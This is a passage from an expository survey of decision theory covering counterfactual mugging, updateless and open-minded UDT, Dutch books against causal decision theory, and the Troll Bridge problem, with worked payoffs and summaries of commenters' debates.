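Showing a Low card only some of the time doesn't help. If she shows it with probability r and never shows a High card, Bob answers her silence with p = 1/(2 − r), and her average loss is 1/(2(2 − r)) dollars, which rises steadily from 25¢ at r = 0 to 50¢ at r = 1.

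Before the draw, Alice would therefore commit to staying silent if she could. Once she sees a Low card, silence costs her 25¢, and the benefit goes to a version of her that drew a High card and doesn't exist.

### Counterfactual mugging

Demski and Garrabrant call the game equivalent to a problem that Nesov introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the money.

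Paying gains the agent nothing now. Averaged over both results of the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. In the card game, a Low card corresponds to tails and silence to paying. Silence costs Alice 25¢ with a Low card and saves her 75¢ with a High one, for an average gain of 25¢.

Nesov rules out the easy solutions. The agent hears about the deal only after the toss, so it can't sign a contract beforehand that would force it to pay. It will never meet Omega again. The coin is deterministic, so the agent can't assume that the toss went the other way in some parallel universe.

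A commenter on the post defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads. If Omega then said that it would have handed over $10,000, but had worked out that the agent would refuse to pay on tails, the agent would certainly wish it were the sort that pays. This is an argument about which policy to have before the toss. Another commenter replied that the coin has in fact landed tails and paying can't change that, which is an argument about which action to take after the toss.

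Refusal looks worse in a symmetric version, where Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that pays in both cases is certain to gain $9,900, while one that refuses in both gets nothing. Nesov's version remains controversial because an agent that is asked to pay gets nothing back, and its willingness to pay benefits it only in the world where the coin landed the other way.

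### Choosing a whole policy

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) pays Omega and keeps Alice's card hidden. Let P(w) be the agent's prior probability for world w, and u(w, π) what an agent with policy π gets there. UDT chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ P(w) · u(w, π).

An updateless agent still reacts to what it sees, because its policy can assign a different action to each observation. But the observation only determines which of those actions the agent takes. It doesn't change the weights P(w), even for worlds it has ruled out.

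Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) distinguishes three versions of UDT. UDT 1.0 considers one observation at a time and uses its prior to estimate how good it would be for its code to output each action on seeing that observation. UDT 1.1 finds the best complete policy and follows it. The two usually agree, but UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent sees a red or a blue light and can hunt stag or hare. Hare is always worth 4. Stag is worth 10 if the agent would hunt stag under both lights, and 0 otherwise. If UDT 1.0 expects to hunt hare under a blue light, it hunts hare under a red one too. UDT 1.1 compares all four policies and hunts stag under both lights.

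UDT 2 represents policies as programs and decides how long to think before choosing one. Demski's *policy selection* is similar but gives the agent a short, fixed time to choose. If the agent doesn't yet know enough, it can choose the policy of thinking longer before committing to anything else.

All of these use other worlds differently from an exploring agent, which uses them only as evidence about what an action would do in its own world. It gives no weight to what it earns in them. In counterfactual mugging, the agent has nothing to learn from the heads world, since Omega has described it completely. It pays because it gives weight to its payoff in the heads world.

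An agent could accept one use and reject the other. *Two Types of Updatelessness* contrasts counterfactual mugging with Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent outthinks the predictor. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that decides from the viewpoint of its earlier self earns more in the situation it is actually in. In counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes exist. An agent that cares only about the real world therefore has a good reason to be updateless in Agent Simulates Predictor, but no obvious reason to pay Omega.

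UDT doesn't need the no-interference condition, because u(w, π) already includes Bob's or Omega's response to what the agent would do in another world. UDT would also refuse the demand for $100 million that an EDT trading program pays.

Choosing a policy also limits what a predictor can do by revealing its prediction. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if an agent would fulfill any of several predictions it heard, the predictor can steer it by choosing which one to announce. But the agent chooses how it responds to announcements, and if it would do the opposite of whatever it hears, an accurate predictor can't tell it a prediction.

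This has two drawbacks besides the huge number of policies to compare. The agent sometimes accepts a sure loss in the only world that exists, and its choices continue to depend on its prior. One commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet either No-mega, with probability p, or Omega. Paying Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Once the agent meets Omega, it knows that No-mega isn't coming, but UDT still requires it to use the p it started with.

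### The bit that the predictor doesn't know

UDT therefore needs a prior that covers every situation the agent might meet. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that an embedded agent can have one. Such an agent must be able to think of new possibilities, so its earlier self didn't know enough to make all its decisions. Realizability is part of the difficulty, since a prior gives no probability to worlds it leaves out, but the difficulty arises even over a single bit.

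The second obstacle in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* concerns an agent and a predictor that each use a logical inductor. Each day, a new bit b is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent knows the day's bit. The predictor is far more powerful but learns the bits much later, so it considers both values equally likely. The predictor can also work out exactly what the agent would do if given a false value of b. The agent takes the 5 or the 10 as usual. On days when b is 1, the agent also gets a large reward if the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the 5 had b been 0.

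With a reward of $100 and perfect prediction, the four policies pay as follows:

| If b = 0, take | If b = 1, take | Payoff when b = 0 | Payoff when b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the 10 | the 10 | $10 | $10 | $10.00 |
| the 10 | the 5 | $10 | $5 | $7.50 |
| the 5 | the 5 | $5 | $105 | $55.00 |
| the 5 | the 10 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

The last policy is best, but Garrabrant's agent settles on the first. When b is 0, no reward is available, so the 10 is worth $5 more. When b is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would do if b were 0, which it can no longer influence, so the 10 is again worth $5 more.

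This failure differs from the one that exploration causes when a predictor can't foresee it, because here the predictor is strong enough to do so. If the agent didn't know b either, it would find that the 5 pays $55 on average and the 10 pays $10, and it would learn to take the 5, so knowing b makes it do worse.

Garrabrant grants that the problem looks contrived but thinks the pattern is common. People who don't know a secret sometimes refuse to say whether they do, even when refusing hurts them socially, so that the same refusal gives nothing away when they do know one. In poker, a player has to play some hands less profitably to disguise others.

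The agent's failure also gives it a reason to rewrite itself. Before it learns b, it can foresee that it will take the 10 either way and earn $10. If it could bind itself to taking the 5 when b is 0, it would expect $57.50, so it would pay up to $47.50 to make that change. Garrabrant calls this a bad sign for any decision theory, especially for anyone trying to understand what an agent using it will do.

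A Bayesian agent could solve the problem by going back to its prior over b and choosing a function from b to actions. A logical inductor can't do this, because no prior gives its current prices when conditioned on the proofs published so far. It could go back to its old prices, but those lack much other information besides the value of b. Demski notes that UDT 2 will commit itself too soon unless its early beliefs at least reflect how poor they are.

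The difficulty is greatest when the uncertain fact is mathematical. In *counterlogical mugging*, Omega uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. An agent that has calculated the digit knows that the other result is contradictory, so it must give weight to a world with different arithmetic in order to pay. A weaker version of the agent could still treat the digit as a coin toss, but it might be too weak to understand Omega's offer.

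Thinking is therefore a kind of updating for UDT. A *universal inductor* is a natural candidate for a prior that has done no thinking. *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes it as roughly a logical inductor that never sees any proofs. Garrabrant says that universal inductors were an attempt to supply such a prior but don't work for this purpose. *Doubts about Updatelessness* reports growing doubt that anyone can achieve full updatelessness, as opposed to the partial kind that policy selection provides.

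### Should an agent refuse to update?

The main argument for refusing to update is reflective stability. An agent that updates will foresee cases, such as counterfactual mugging, in which its later self acts against its present wishes, so it will want to bind that later self. An agent that always follows the policy it preferred at the start has no such reason to bind itself.

Critics reply that it can be irrational to follow a policy after learning that it will only do harm. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes a deadlock over functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT. The philosopher William MacAskill treats some of the theory's recommendations as a decisive objection to it, and Schwarz, who refereed the paper that introduced it, calls them "insane". Its defenders find the same recommendations sensible. The post suggests that the defenders are discussing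 which commitments to make, while academic decision theorists are asking what to do.

Refusing to update also gives an agent a strategic advantage. In the game of chicken, an agent committed to going straight whatever happens forces an opponent who knows this to swerve. Demski accepts this in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, but argues that the advantage disappears when both drivers are updateless. Each wants to settle its policy before the other does, and to know how the other's policy will depend on its own without first seeing what the other has decided. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". A policy is harder to choose than an action, and the race leaves less time to choose it.

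Demski thinks coordination requires learning. Most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium have them play the game repeatedly, in reality or in imagination. Even agents that seem to agree by pure logic fit this pattern. FairBot cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma exactly when it can prove that the other player will. The standard way to compute its choice uses a series of rounds, in which FairBot cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. But repetition creates many possible equilibria, some of them very bad, and an agent that decides before observing anything can't tell which one it is in. Two updateless agents may not even share a prior, since they set aside whatever they have learned in common.

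In the comments, one reader doubted that others could exploit an agent for thinking more. The reader proposed a proof-based version of UDT that goes straight in chicken if it can prove that its opponent will swerve, and otherwise swerves. Another commenter asked what a person with far less computing power should do against this agent. The person should go straight, because the agent will simulate that choice, treat it as fixed and swerve. The more powerful reasoner therefore loses, as the reader eventually agreed.

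Another comment was that multiplayer games have no best player, because the best strategy depends on who else is playing. Demski agreed, but replied that a theory can at least identify the best strategy for a one-player problem given the agent's uncertainty, and that UDT offers nothing as satisfying for multiplayer games.

Demski still thinks it is worthwhile to be updateless about empirical facts such as coin tosses. Being updateless about logical facts doesn't seem to make sense, but Demski is uneasy about treating the two so differently, and suggests that an agent might learn to behave updatelessly where that helps, without starting from a fixed prior.

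### Letting in new possibilities

An agent that commits to a plan early may later think of something that would have changed its mind. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin call an agent *closed-minded* if it keeps to its plan anyway. An *open-minded* agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of, and switches to the policy that is best under that prior.

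Their example is a game of chicken against a predictor that foresees the agent's policy and moves first. The agent gets −10 in a crash, −1 if it alone swerves, and 0 if only the predictor swerves. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that the agent will go straight whatever the predictor does, so the agent plans to go straight. Then it sees the predictor go straight, and realises for the first time that some predictors might be crazy and go straight whatever they foresee.

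Let c be the prior probability that the agent now thinks it should have given to a crazy predictor. Always going straight is worth −10c, because it leads to a crash only with a crazy predictor. Swerving whenever the predictor goes straight is worth −1. The open-minded agent therefore swerves if c is above 1/10. For example, if c is 1/2, going straight is worth −5, so the agent swerves. The predictor's move only brings the possibility of a crazy predictor to the agent's attention. The agent remains updateless because it doesn't use the move as evidence about c.

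A normal predictor can exploit this by deliberately going straight. The agent then thinks of crazy predictors and swerves, getting −1 where a closed-minded agent would have got 0. Macé and colleagues also define a version that keeps its old plan whenever revising it would let someone exploit the agent this way. That version crashes into every crazy predictor, so it averages −5 by its own revised prior. They show that no rule can always be both optimal by the revised prior and unexploitable, and they prefer optimality.

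A commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The reply was that the agent gives up no expected value if that value is calculated using the prior it now thinks it should have had. This answers the objection only if the new prior is a good one, and Macé and colleagues leave open how to choose it.

One popular rule for adding a new possibility keeps the ratios between the old probabilities. If two possibilities had probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and a third now gets 10%, they fall to 60% and 30%. But discovering a new possibility can itself be evidence for one of the old ones over the other. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, says that epistemologists have no satisfactory account of such changes. A Bayesian who adds hypotheses can also lose the usual guarantee of converging on the truth. *On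 the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* shows this for one well-known proposal, but also gives a version that keeps a form of the guarantee.

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) goes further and has the agent eventually update on ordinary observations as well. Suppose Omega returns every week, always referring to the same toss, and would have paid $10,000 every week had the coin landed heads. If the agent values every extra dollar equally, UDT pays $100 a week forever. After 100 weeks it has paid $10,000 for the benefit of a world that never existed, and it would do the same if Omega used a digit of π instead of a coin toss.

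The prior can also prevent UDT from learning which problem it faces. Demski imagines an agent whose prior gives a 50% chance of living in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update everywhere else. If the reward exceeds $4,950, the agent refuses a single counterfactual mugging on Earth. It keeps refusing however long it has lived on Earth, because nothing it sees there reduces the weight of Lizard World. A lower prior probability only raises the reward needed, to about $4.9 million at one in 1,000. To learn, an agent needs a broad prior, which will contain many such worlds.

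Demski proposes a condition called *Eventual Learning*. At time t, the agent follows UDT with the beliefs it would have after updating on its first f(t) observations, where f(t) grows without limit but can lag well behind t. For example, an agent in week 100 might use its beliefs from week 50. It would soon stop paying for the single toss, because it would have updated on the result. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the agent would keep paying, because it wouldn't yet have updated on the latest result. It would also eventually disregard Lizard World.

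In the 2023 proposal, by contrast, agents revise the prior only when they become aware of new possibilities or change their minds about how to choose priors, according to a proponent's comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*.

Demski also suggests that the agent's possible worlds should bargain with one another. Suppose the agent has $500, Omega will ask five times about the same toss, and the bargain maximises the product of the agent's final wealth in the two worlds. Paying twice leaves $20,500 in the heads world and $300 in the tails world, a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times gives $30,500 × $200, or 6.1 million, so the agent pays only twice. Demski admits that this is only a sketch. In a single counterfactual mugging, the tails world can get nothing from the heads world in return for paying.

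One objection is that an agent that eventually updates will again want to bind its later self. Demski replies that nobody has proved that UDT would avoid rewriting itself. An agent that can see the trouble with its broad prior might well choose to change. The case for never updating also assumes that the prior is right. Suppose the designers of an AI want it to use their own prior but can't tell which of two candidates that is. They would want the AI to find out which is correct and switch to it, especially if a compromise between the two would be disastrous according to the correct one. Demski thinks agents are in the same position with their own priors.

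One commenter agreed that an agent can't be both perfectly updateless and able to learn, and compared this with traps, where caution depends on the prior and prevents the agent from learning everything it could. The commenter proposes being updateless about physics but learning about logic in the ordinary way. The agent would then pay Omega when Omega uses a coin toss, but would eventually stop paying when Omega uses a digit of π. The commenter believes that a formal version implies something like Eventual Learning, but has not yet proved it.

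## Must counterfactual expectations equal conditional ones?

An agent that learns from other worlds can have two values for the same action: a *counterfactual expectation*, which is the payoff it thinks it would get if it took the action, and the conditional expectation that EDT uses. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski (2021) concludes that the two should be equal, because he can Dutch-book any agent for which they differ.

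### A bet on the difference

Demski's argument covers every agent that chooses by counterfactuals, whether it gets them from physics, logic or simulated worlds. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will take one box. The predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes. The probability that the opaque box is full is then

0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198.

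The counterfactual expectation for taking one box is therefore $19,800, and the conditional expectation is $990,000. A bookmaker can exploit this difference with a contract that is void if the agent takes both boxes. If the agent takes one box, the contract pays its holder the contents of the opaque box minus $19,800, so the holder owes $19,800 if the box is empty.

1. Before the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers the contract for $200. The agent bets by its ordinary beliefs, which make the contract worth 0.01 × ($990,000 − $19,800) = $9,702, so it buys.
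2. As the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers $100 to take the contract back. When the agent considers taking one box, it now expects to find $19,800, so the contract looks worthless. When it considers taking both, the contract is void. Selling looks $100 better in both cases.
3. The agent sells. It has lost $100, whatever the boxes hold.

If the counterfactual expectation is higher than the conditional one, the bookmaker reverses the contract. He needs to know only the two expectations and the probability of the action, and the agent knows all three, so he isn't profiting from inside information.

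The argument works only if the agent gives the action a probability above zero. If that probability is 0.01% instead of 1%, the contract is worth only about $98 to the agent, and at zero it is worth nothing. Demski therefore suggests that a limited reasoner might be allowed larger and longer-lasting gaps between the two expectations for actions it rarely takes. A defender of CDT can go further and say that an agent should work out what it will do. The two expectations then agree for the action it is certain to take, and nobody can bet with it about the other actions. Demski replies that real agents are mostly unsure of their actions, and that a decision theory should give them good advice too.

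One critic asked where the 1% comes from. If the agent takes one box only because an exploration step forces it to, it isn't choosing at that moment, so it need not sell the contract then. It sells on the ordinary days, when the contract is void anyway, and keeps it on the days when the contract pays. Demski conceded that this agent avoids exploitation, but replied that CDT would still *recommend* selling in every case, so its advice is exploitable. That reply may satisfy a philosopher judging theories, but exploitable advice is less worrying for someone building an agent.

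Another commenter made a similar point about accidents. The agent that goes right only when a cosmic ray has damaged it buys insurance that pays out if it goes right. It sells the insurance when it decides to go left, but occasionally goes right anyway. If the agent distinguished between deciding to go right and actually going right, the ray would be part of its environment, and it might have no reason to sell.

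Two other objections concern the bets. The first is that holding a contract worth up to $980,200 could change the agent's mind about which boxes to take. Demski suggests scaling everything down, say by a factor of 1,000, but admits that this isn't wholly convincing and that an agent's beliefs about its own actions might follow different laws of probability. He doesn't know what those would be. The second is that the agent might reasonably reject, at the moment of choice, a bet that looked good earlier, because it has now learned what it is doing. But the agent makes the same judgment about every action it considers. If it can foresee that it will want to sell no matter what it learns, it shouldn't have bought.

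An agent can pass this test and still do badly. If it takes one box only when its private bits make it do so, taking one box is no evidence about the prediction. The two expectations are then equal, so the bookmaker can't exploit the agent, but the agent still takes both boxes the rest of the time.

The argument also doesn't settle which of the two expectations should change. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz mentions philosophers who think that deliberating agents should treat their actions as evidentially independent of the past. On that view, the conditional expectations change to match the causal ones, so an EDT agent takes both boxes too.

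### Buying a box that is probably empty

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) shows how to extract money from CDT agents without side bets on their actions. In its *Adversarial Offer*, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows all this.

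Whichever box the buyer takes, it holds $3 only if the seller was wrong. The purchase is worth

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25,

so an EDT agent declines. A CDT agent reasons from what is already in the boxes. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of the boxes is full with a probability of 1/2 or more. Buying that box looks worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, and the CDT agent buys it.

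So far, the buyer loses money only in expectation. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the loss certain by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday, but on Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes. A CDT buyer knows that it will buy one, and on Monday it views that purchase as an outsider would, as an expected loss of $0.25. It therefore pays the $0.20, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

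CDT agents also disagree with their later selves in Newcomb's problem, where they would pay to become one-boxers before the prediction but not after it. A defender can explain that change by pointing to the prediction itself, since the agent can't influence it once it has been made. In the opt-out case the prediction comes before both choices, and nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. The result is also hard to reconcile with the usual argument for taking both boxes, that one shouldn't choose an act known to be worse than some identifiable alternative. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* reports the philosopher Arif Ahmed's claim that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. Paying on Monday is part of a sequence that is certain to do worse than refusing twice.

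An agent that learns from exploration the seller doesn't foresee has the same weakness as the CDT agent. Suppose it ordinarily buys nothing. When the seller predicts this correctly, both boxes hold $3, and each exploratory purchase makes $2. The agent therefore starts buying a box on purpose. It then finds that the box it usually buys is mostly empty, while the other is mostly full when it buys that one to explore. It switches to the other box, and the seller changes its predictions to match.

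Unpredictability would protect a CDT agent only if it were complete. A seller who guesses right 51% of the time can put $2.02 in the box instead of $3. The CDT agent values the better box at $1.01 or more and buys it, but finds the money only 49% of the time, so it loses about a cent on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that most people follow exploitable patterns even in rock-paper-scissors, and that anyone who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

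Tossing a coin helps only if the seller cannot respond to it. If she can see the buyer toss one, she can empty both boxes in response. The toss then *causes* the loss, so a CDT agent goes back to buying a box without tossing.

Some replies modify CDT and keep its preference for two boxes in Newcomb's problem:

- The agent could restrict itself to ratifiable choices, those that still look best once it knows it will make them. Without a coin, there are none here. An agent that knows it will buy one box prefers the other, and one that knows it will buy nothing prefers to buy.
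- The agent could follow the policy it would have committed to on Monday. This avoids the certain loss, but it makes no difference to the single offer, where the agent still buys. It also makes the answer to Newcomb's problem depend on trivia. If the agent had any choice to make before the predictor observed it, even whether to eat a peppermint, it should take one box, because that is what it would have committed to then.
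- The agent could hold several probability distributions at once and judge each option by the worst of them. Each box is then probably empty on some distribution, so the agent declines both.
- The agent could be averse to risk. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, argues that in a closely related case CDT recommends the risky option only if the agent is risk-neutral. Adversarial Offer stipulates a risk-neutral buyer, so this reply rejects a premise and leaves the calculation alone.

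Another reply is to doubt that such comparisons prove anything. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, says that for almost any two theories, there are cases where one does better on average than the other, and he gives a case with several choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that any theory does badly in a problem that rewards people for using another one. They think their case is different because the CDT agent could walk away without losing anything but chooses to lose money. Even that doesn't persuade everyone. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* describes a game in which a CDT agent paired with its own clone always loses $5, but still maintains that CDT is right.

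In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a coin toss determines how often someone wakes with no memory of earlier awakenings, and philosophers dispute whether she should then give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) combines its own Dutch book with an earlier one to show that a CDT agent loses money on either answer. The paper argues that this happens because CDT lets outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence its decision. A CDT agent does something similar in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, because it compares its $1,000 with a $1,001,000 that nobody who takes both boxes ever gets.

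### Troll Bridge

If counterfactual and conditional expectations should be equal, the simplest approach is to use conditional expectations and drop counterfactuals. Troll Bridge is the main case against doing so. The earlier version, in which a troll punishes exploration, is a weaker form of a problem about logic. *Troll Bridge* credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Crossing safely is worth +10 and staying is worth 0. A troll may blow up the bridge while the agent is on it, which is worth −10, but he does so only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. The agent's beliefs *respect logic*, meaning that it gives probability 1 to whatever its logic proves and 0 to whatever its logic refutes. It decides as follows:

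1. If it gives crossing a probability of zero, it crosses. If it gives staying a probability of zero, it stays. (This is the chicken rule with probabilities in place of proofs.)
2. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stays if they are equal.

The troll counts crossing because of the chicken rule as dumb. If the agent's logic is sound, this never happens, so the agent could cross and get 10. Yet the agent can prove the sentence P, "if I cross, I get −10":

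1. Assume that P is provable, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if crossing has the higher conditional expectation or a probability of zero.
3. Since P is provable, the agent is certain of it. If crossing has a probability above zero, its conditional expectation is −10, which is worse than staying.
4. So crossing has a probability of zero, and the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.
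5. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable without the assumption.

The agent is now certain that crossing yields −10, so it stays. Its choice doesn't depend on how likely it thinks its logic is to be unsound, so it isn't acting out of caution. If the explosion had a utility of only −0.000001, the same proof would work and the agent would still give up the 10. According to the post, the agent doesn't need unlimited reasoning. It only has to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one.

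In the original version, the agent works with proofs alone and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent. A similar argument shows that this agent stays. Its refusal is easier to excuse, because it can't prove its own consistency and has no way of weighing a small risk. But its reason for staying looks wrong, because it is certain that the bridge would explode, as if walking across could make arithmetic inconsistent.

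*Troll Bridge* compares this with the standard medical objection to EDT, as in the case of the parasite and the kitten, but here the rejected action is evidence of bad logic rather than of a disease.

Experience of crossing safely doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep crossing. Suppose it explores, and the troll also punishes exploratory crossings. A logical inductor that chooses by conditional expectations may cross deliberately for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then stop when it finds the proof.

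The problem also shows a dilemma about whether to use the chicken rule. Without it, a proof-based agent can reject good actions because of spurious proofs, as in the five-and-ten problem. But the rule gives the agent a way of crossing the bridge that counts as dumb, and the proof about the troll depends on this.

The version that punishes only exploration is weaker because its outcome depends on the agent's initial estimate of the value of crossing. A reinforcement learner that starts with a high enough estimate will cross on purpose, get its reward and keep crossing. One that starts with a low estimate will cross only to explore, and the bridge will explode each time. A stricter troll could also blow up the bridge whenever a record of successful crossings doesn't justify crossing. No agent could then build up such a record, so refusing to cross would be sensible. *A Counterexample to an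 Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* states the logical problem without a troll, using payoffs of 10, 5 and 0.

### Is the bridge fair?

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning sounds sane when put in plain words. If the proof-based agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up and the agent should not cross.

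Demski answered with a chess example. A player sees that moving her queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. She then reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger and that a poor player would bungle the rest. She concludes that she shouldn't make the move, even though she has found no flaw in the move itself.

The commenter replied that someone whose skill varies from day to day *should* be careful about moves that appeal to bad players. Demski agreed, provided there is a separate reason to think the move is bad. He objected to circular reasoning, where the move is bad only because bad moves will follow it, and bad moves will follow only because making this one shows that the player is bad. He allowed that the proof-based agent might be closer to the sensible player. This does not excuse the agent that uses probabilities, since it could have crossed as a calculated risk.

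Others disputed what the agent can control. One commenter argued that if the agent's source code implies that it won't cross, then crossing really would make its logic inconsistent, and an agent that can't prove its logic consistent has to take this possibility into account. Another thought that an observer who knows the source code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but that the agent itself should consider only what its crossing would cause. Demski agreed with this second comment, which comes close to restating CDT.

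The problem's fairness seems to depend on what the troll punishes. One reader proposed a troll that blows up the bridge whenever an agent crosses despite a proof that crossing is bad. Agents that use counterfactuals then fail as well. Demski thinks such a troll punishes everyone who doesn't choose as EDT does, and since EDT doesn't cross, nobody should. The problem counts against an agent's reasoning only if the agent fails regardless of its initial beliefs and had a way to succeed. The version with the chicken rule meets both conditions.

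An agent could also escape by respecting logic only loosely, so that a proof doesn't make it fully certain. Demski finds this unsatisfying because every other consideration favours taking proofs seriously. An agent that doesn't take them seriously gives money away to anyone who does.

### Permissive and restrictive counterfactuals

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* tries to satisfy both arguments. It starts from an analogy with probability theory, which requires the probabilities of rain and no rain tomorrow to add up to 1 but doesn't specify what either should be. Perhaps counterfactuals are subjective in the same way, and a theory of them should only rule out incoherent combinations.

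For some time, Eisenstat favoured what Demski calls the *permissive* theory. It treats the counterfactual "if B were true, A would be true" as basic, so the agent doesn't calculate it from anything else. The main constraint is that if the counterfactual holds and B is true, A must also be true. An agent can therefore test a counterfactual about an action by taking the action. Any further rules must be weak enough to let a rational agent take both boxes. The theory has no chicken rule or forced exploration, so the agent tries an unfamiliar action only when it expects the information to be worth what it might lose by trying the action.

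This agent can cross the bridge. Even if it has proved that crossing yields −10, it may still expect that it *would* get 10 if it crossed. The step from "crossing is provably bad" to "the agent doesn't cross" then fails, so the proof fails too. But the permissive theory also allows the gaps between counterfactual and conditional expectations that the bookmaker exploits, and Eisenstat eventually accepted Demski's argument against it.

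Demski's own candidate is the *restrictive* theory. It adds enough constraints to make the counterfactual and conditional expectations converge wherever the agent gets good feedback, but doesn't define either in terms of the other. Suppose an agent's two expectations for crossing are both 10. The Löb argument starts from a hypothetical proof that crossing yields −10. Given that proof, the conditional expectation would fall to −10, but the counterfactual one could stay at 10, so the agent would cross because crossing looks good. The troll would then have no reason to object, and the agent would get 10. The argument therefore fails, no such proof exists, and the conditional expectation never falls. The two expectations differ only in a case that doesn't arise, so the bookmaker has nothing to exploit.

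### Why a bad hypothesis survives

The difficulty is to find constraints that have this effect. Demski illustrates it with a repeated Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take one box. Let P be the probability that the agent takes one box. Two groups of traders in the agent's logical inductor disagree about the counterfactuals:

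| | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Physical hypothesis | 10P | 1 + 10P |
| Logical hypothesis | 10 | 1 |

The prediction is fixed under the physical hypothesis and changes with the action under the logical one. If everyone can tell what the agent will do, both hypotheses give the same payoff for the action it takes. When P is 0, for example, taking both boxes pays $1 under either hypothesis. They differ only on the action the agent doesn't take, so it learns nothing about which is correct.

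Now suppose the physical hypothesis sets the prices and the agent's choice is a toss-up, so P is 1/2. A contract on the value of taking one box costs $5, and a contract on the value of taking both costs $6. A trader who believes the logical hypothesis buys the first contract and sells the second. The agent takes one box and gets $10, so the first contract settles at $10 and the trader makes $5.

The other contract also stays in force, which offsets this apparent defeat for the physical hypothesis. Everyone now knows that the agent took one box, so P is 1, and under the physical hypothesis taking both boxes is worth 1 + 10 = $11. The agent has in effect concluded that the box was full and that it could have had the extra dollar. Nothing it observes later will contradict this, because that choice is over. The trader sold this contract at $6 and it now trades at $11, so the trader has lost the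 $5 again.

| | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| One-box contract, bought at $5 | worth $10, gain $5 | worth $0, loss $5 |
| Two-box contract, sold at $6 | worth $11, loss $5 | worth $1, gain $5 |
| Total if both contracts stand | $0 | $0 |
| Total if the untaken action's contract is refunded | gain $5 | gain $5 |

The last row shows how refunds would help. If the market cancelled every contract on an action the agent didn't take, the trader would make $5 either way, and those who believed the physical hypothesis would keep losing money until the agent learned to take one box. Refunds had the opposite effect in the five-and-ten problem, where they protected the rich trader who kept the $10 underpriced, because the agent never took the $10. Here, both actions have a real chance of happening.

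Demski asks whether the logical hypothesis might profit from a cleverer strategy, or might steadily lose money. In this simplified example, it breaks even. Buying only the one-box contract wouldn't help, because the hypothesis would gain $5 half the time and lose $5 the other half.

Ordinary conditional bets would provide the refunds, but they bring back the Troll Bridge problem, because the price of a bet on "A, given B" has to respond to a proof that B rules out A. Demski wants a more basic kind of conditional bet, one that pays out or gets refunded depending only on what happens. If crossing the bridge never ends badly in reality, the price of such a bet could stay high whatever the agent had proved. This would mean giving up the usual formula for conditional probability even when the condition has nonzero probability, which is more radical than what philosophers have usually proposed.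 The agent would probably still need the chicken rule, because it learns nothing from a bet that always gets refunded.

The physical hypothesis has some merit too. Eisenstat once suggested that an agent might reasonably suspect that the predictor rewards experiments. If so, the agent got $10 because it took one box to see what would happen, and would have got nothing if it had taken one box for the money. No experiment can refute this. But an agent that always had such suspicions couldn't learn from trying the $10 bill either.

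### What remains to be proved

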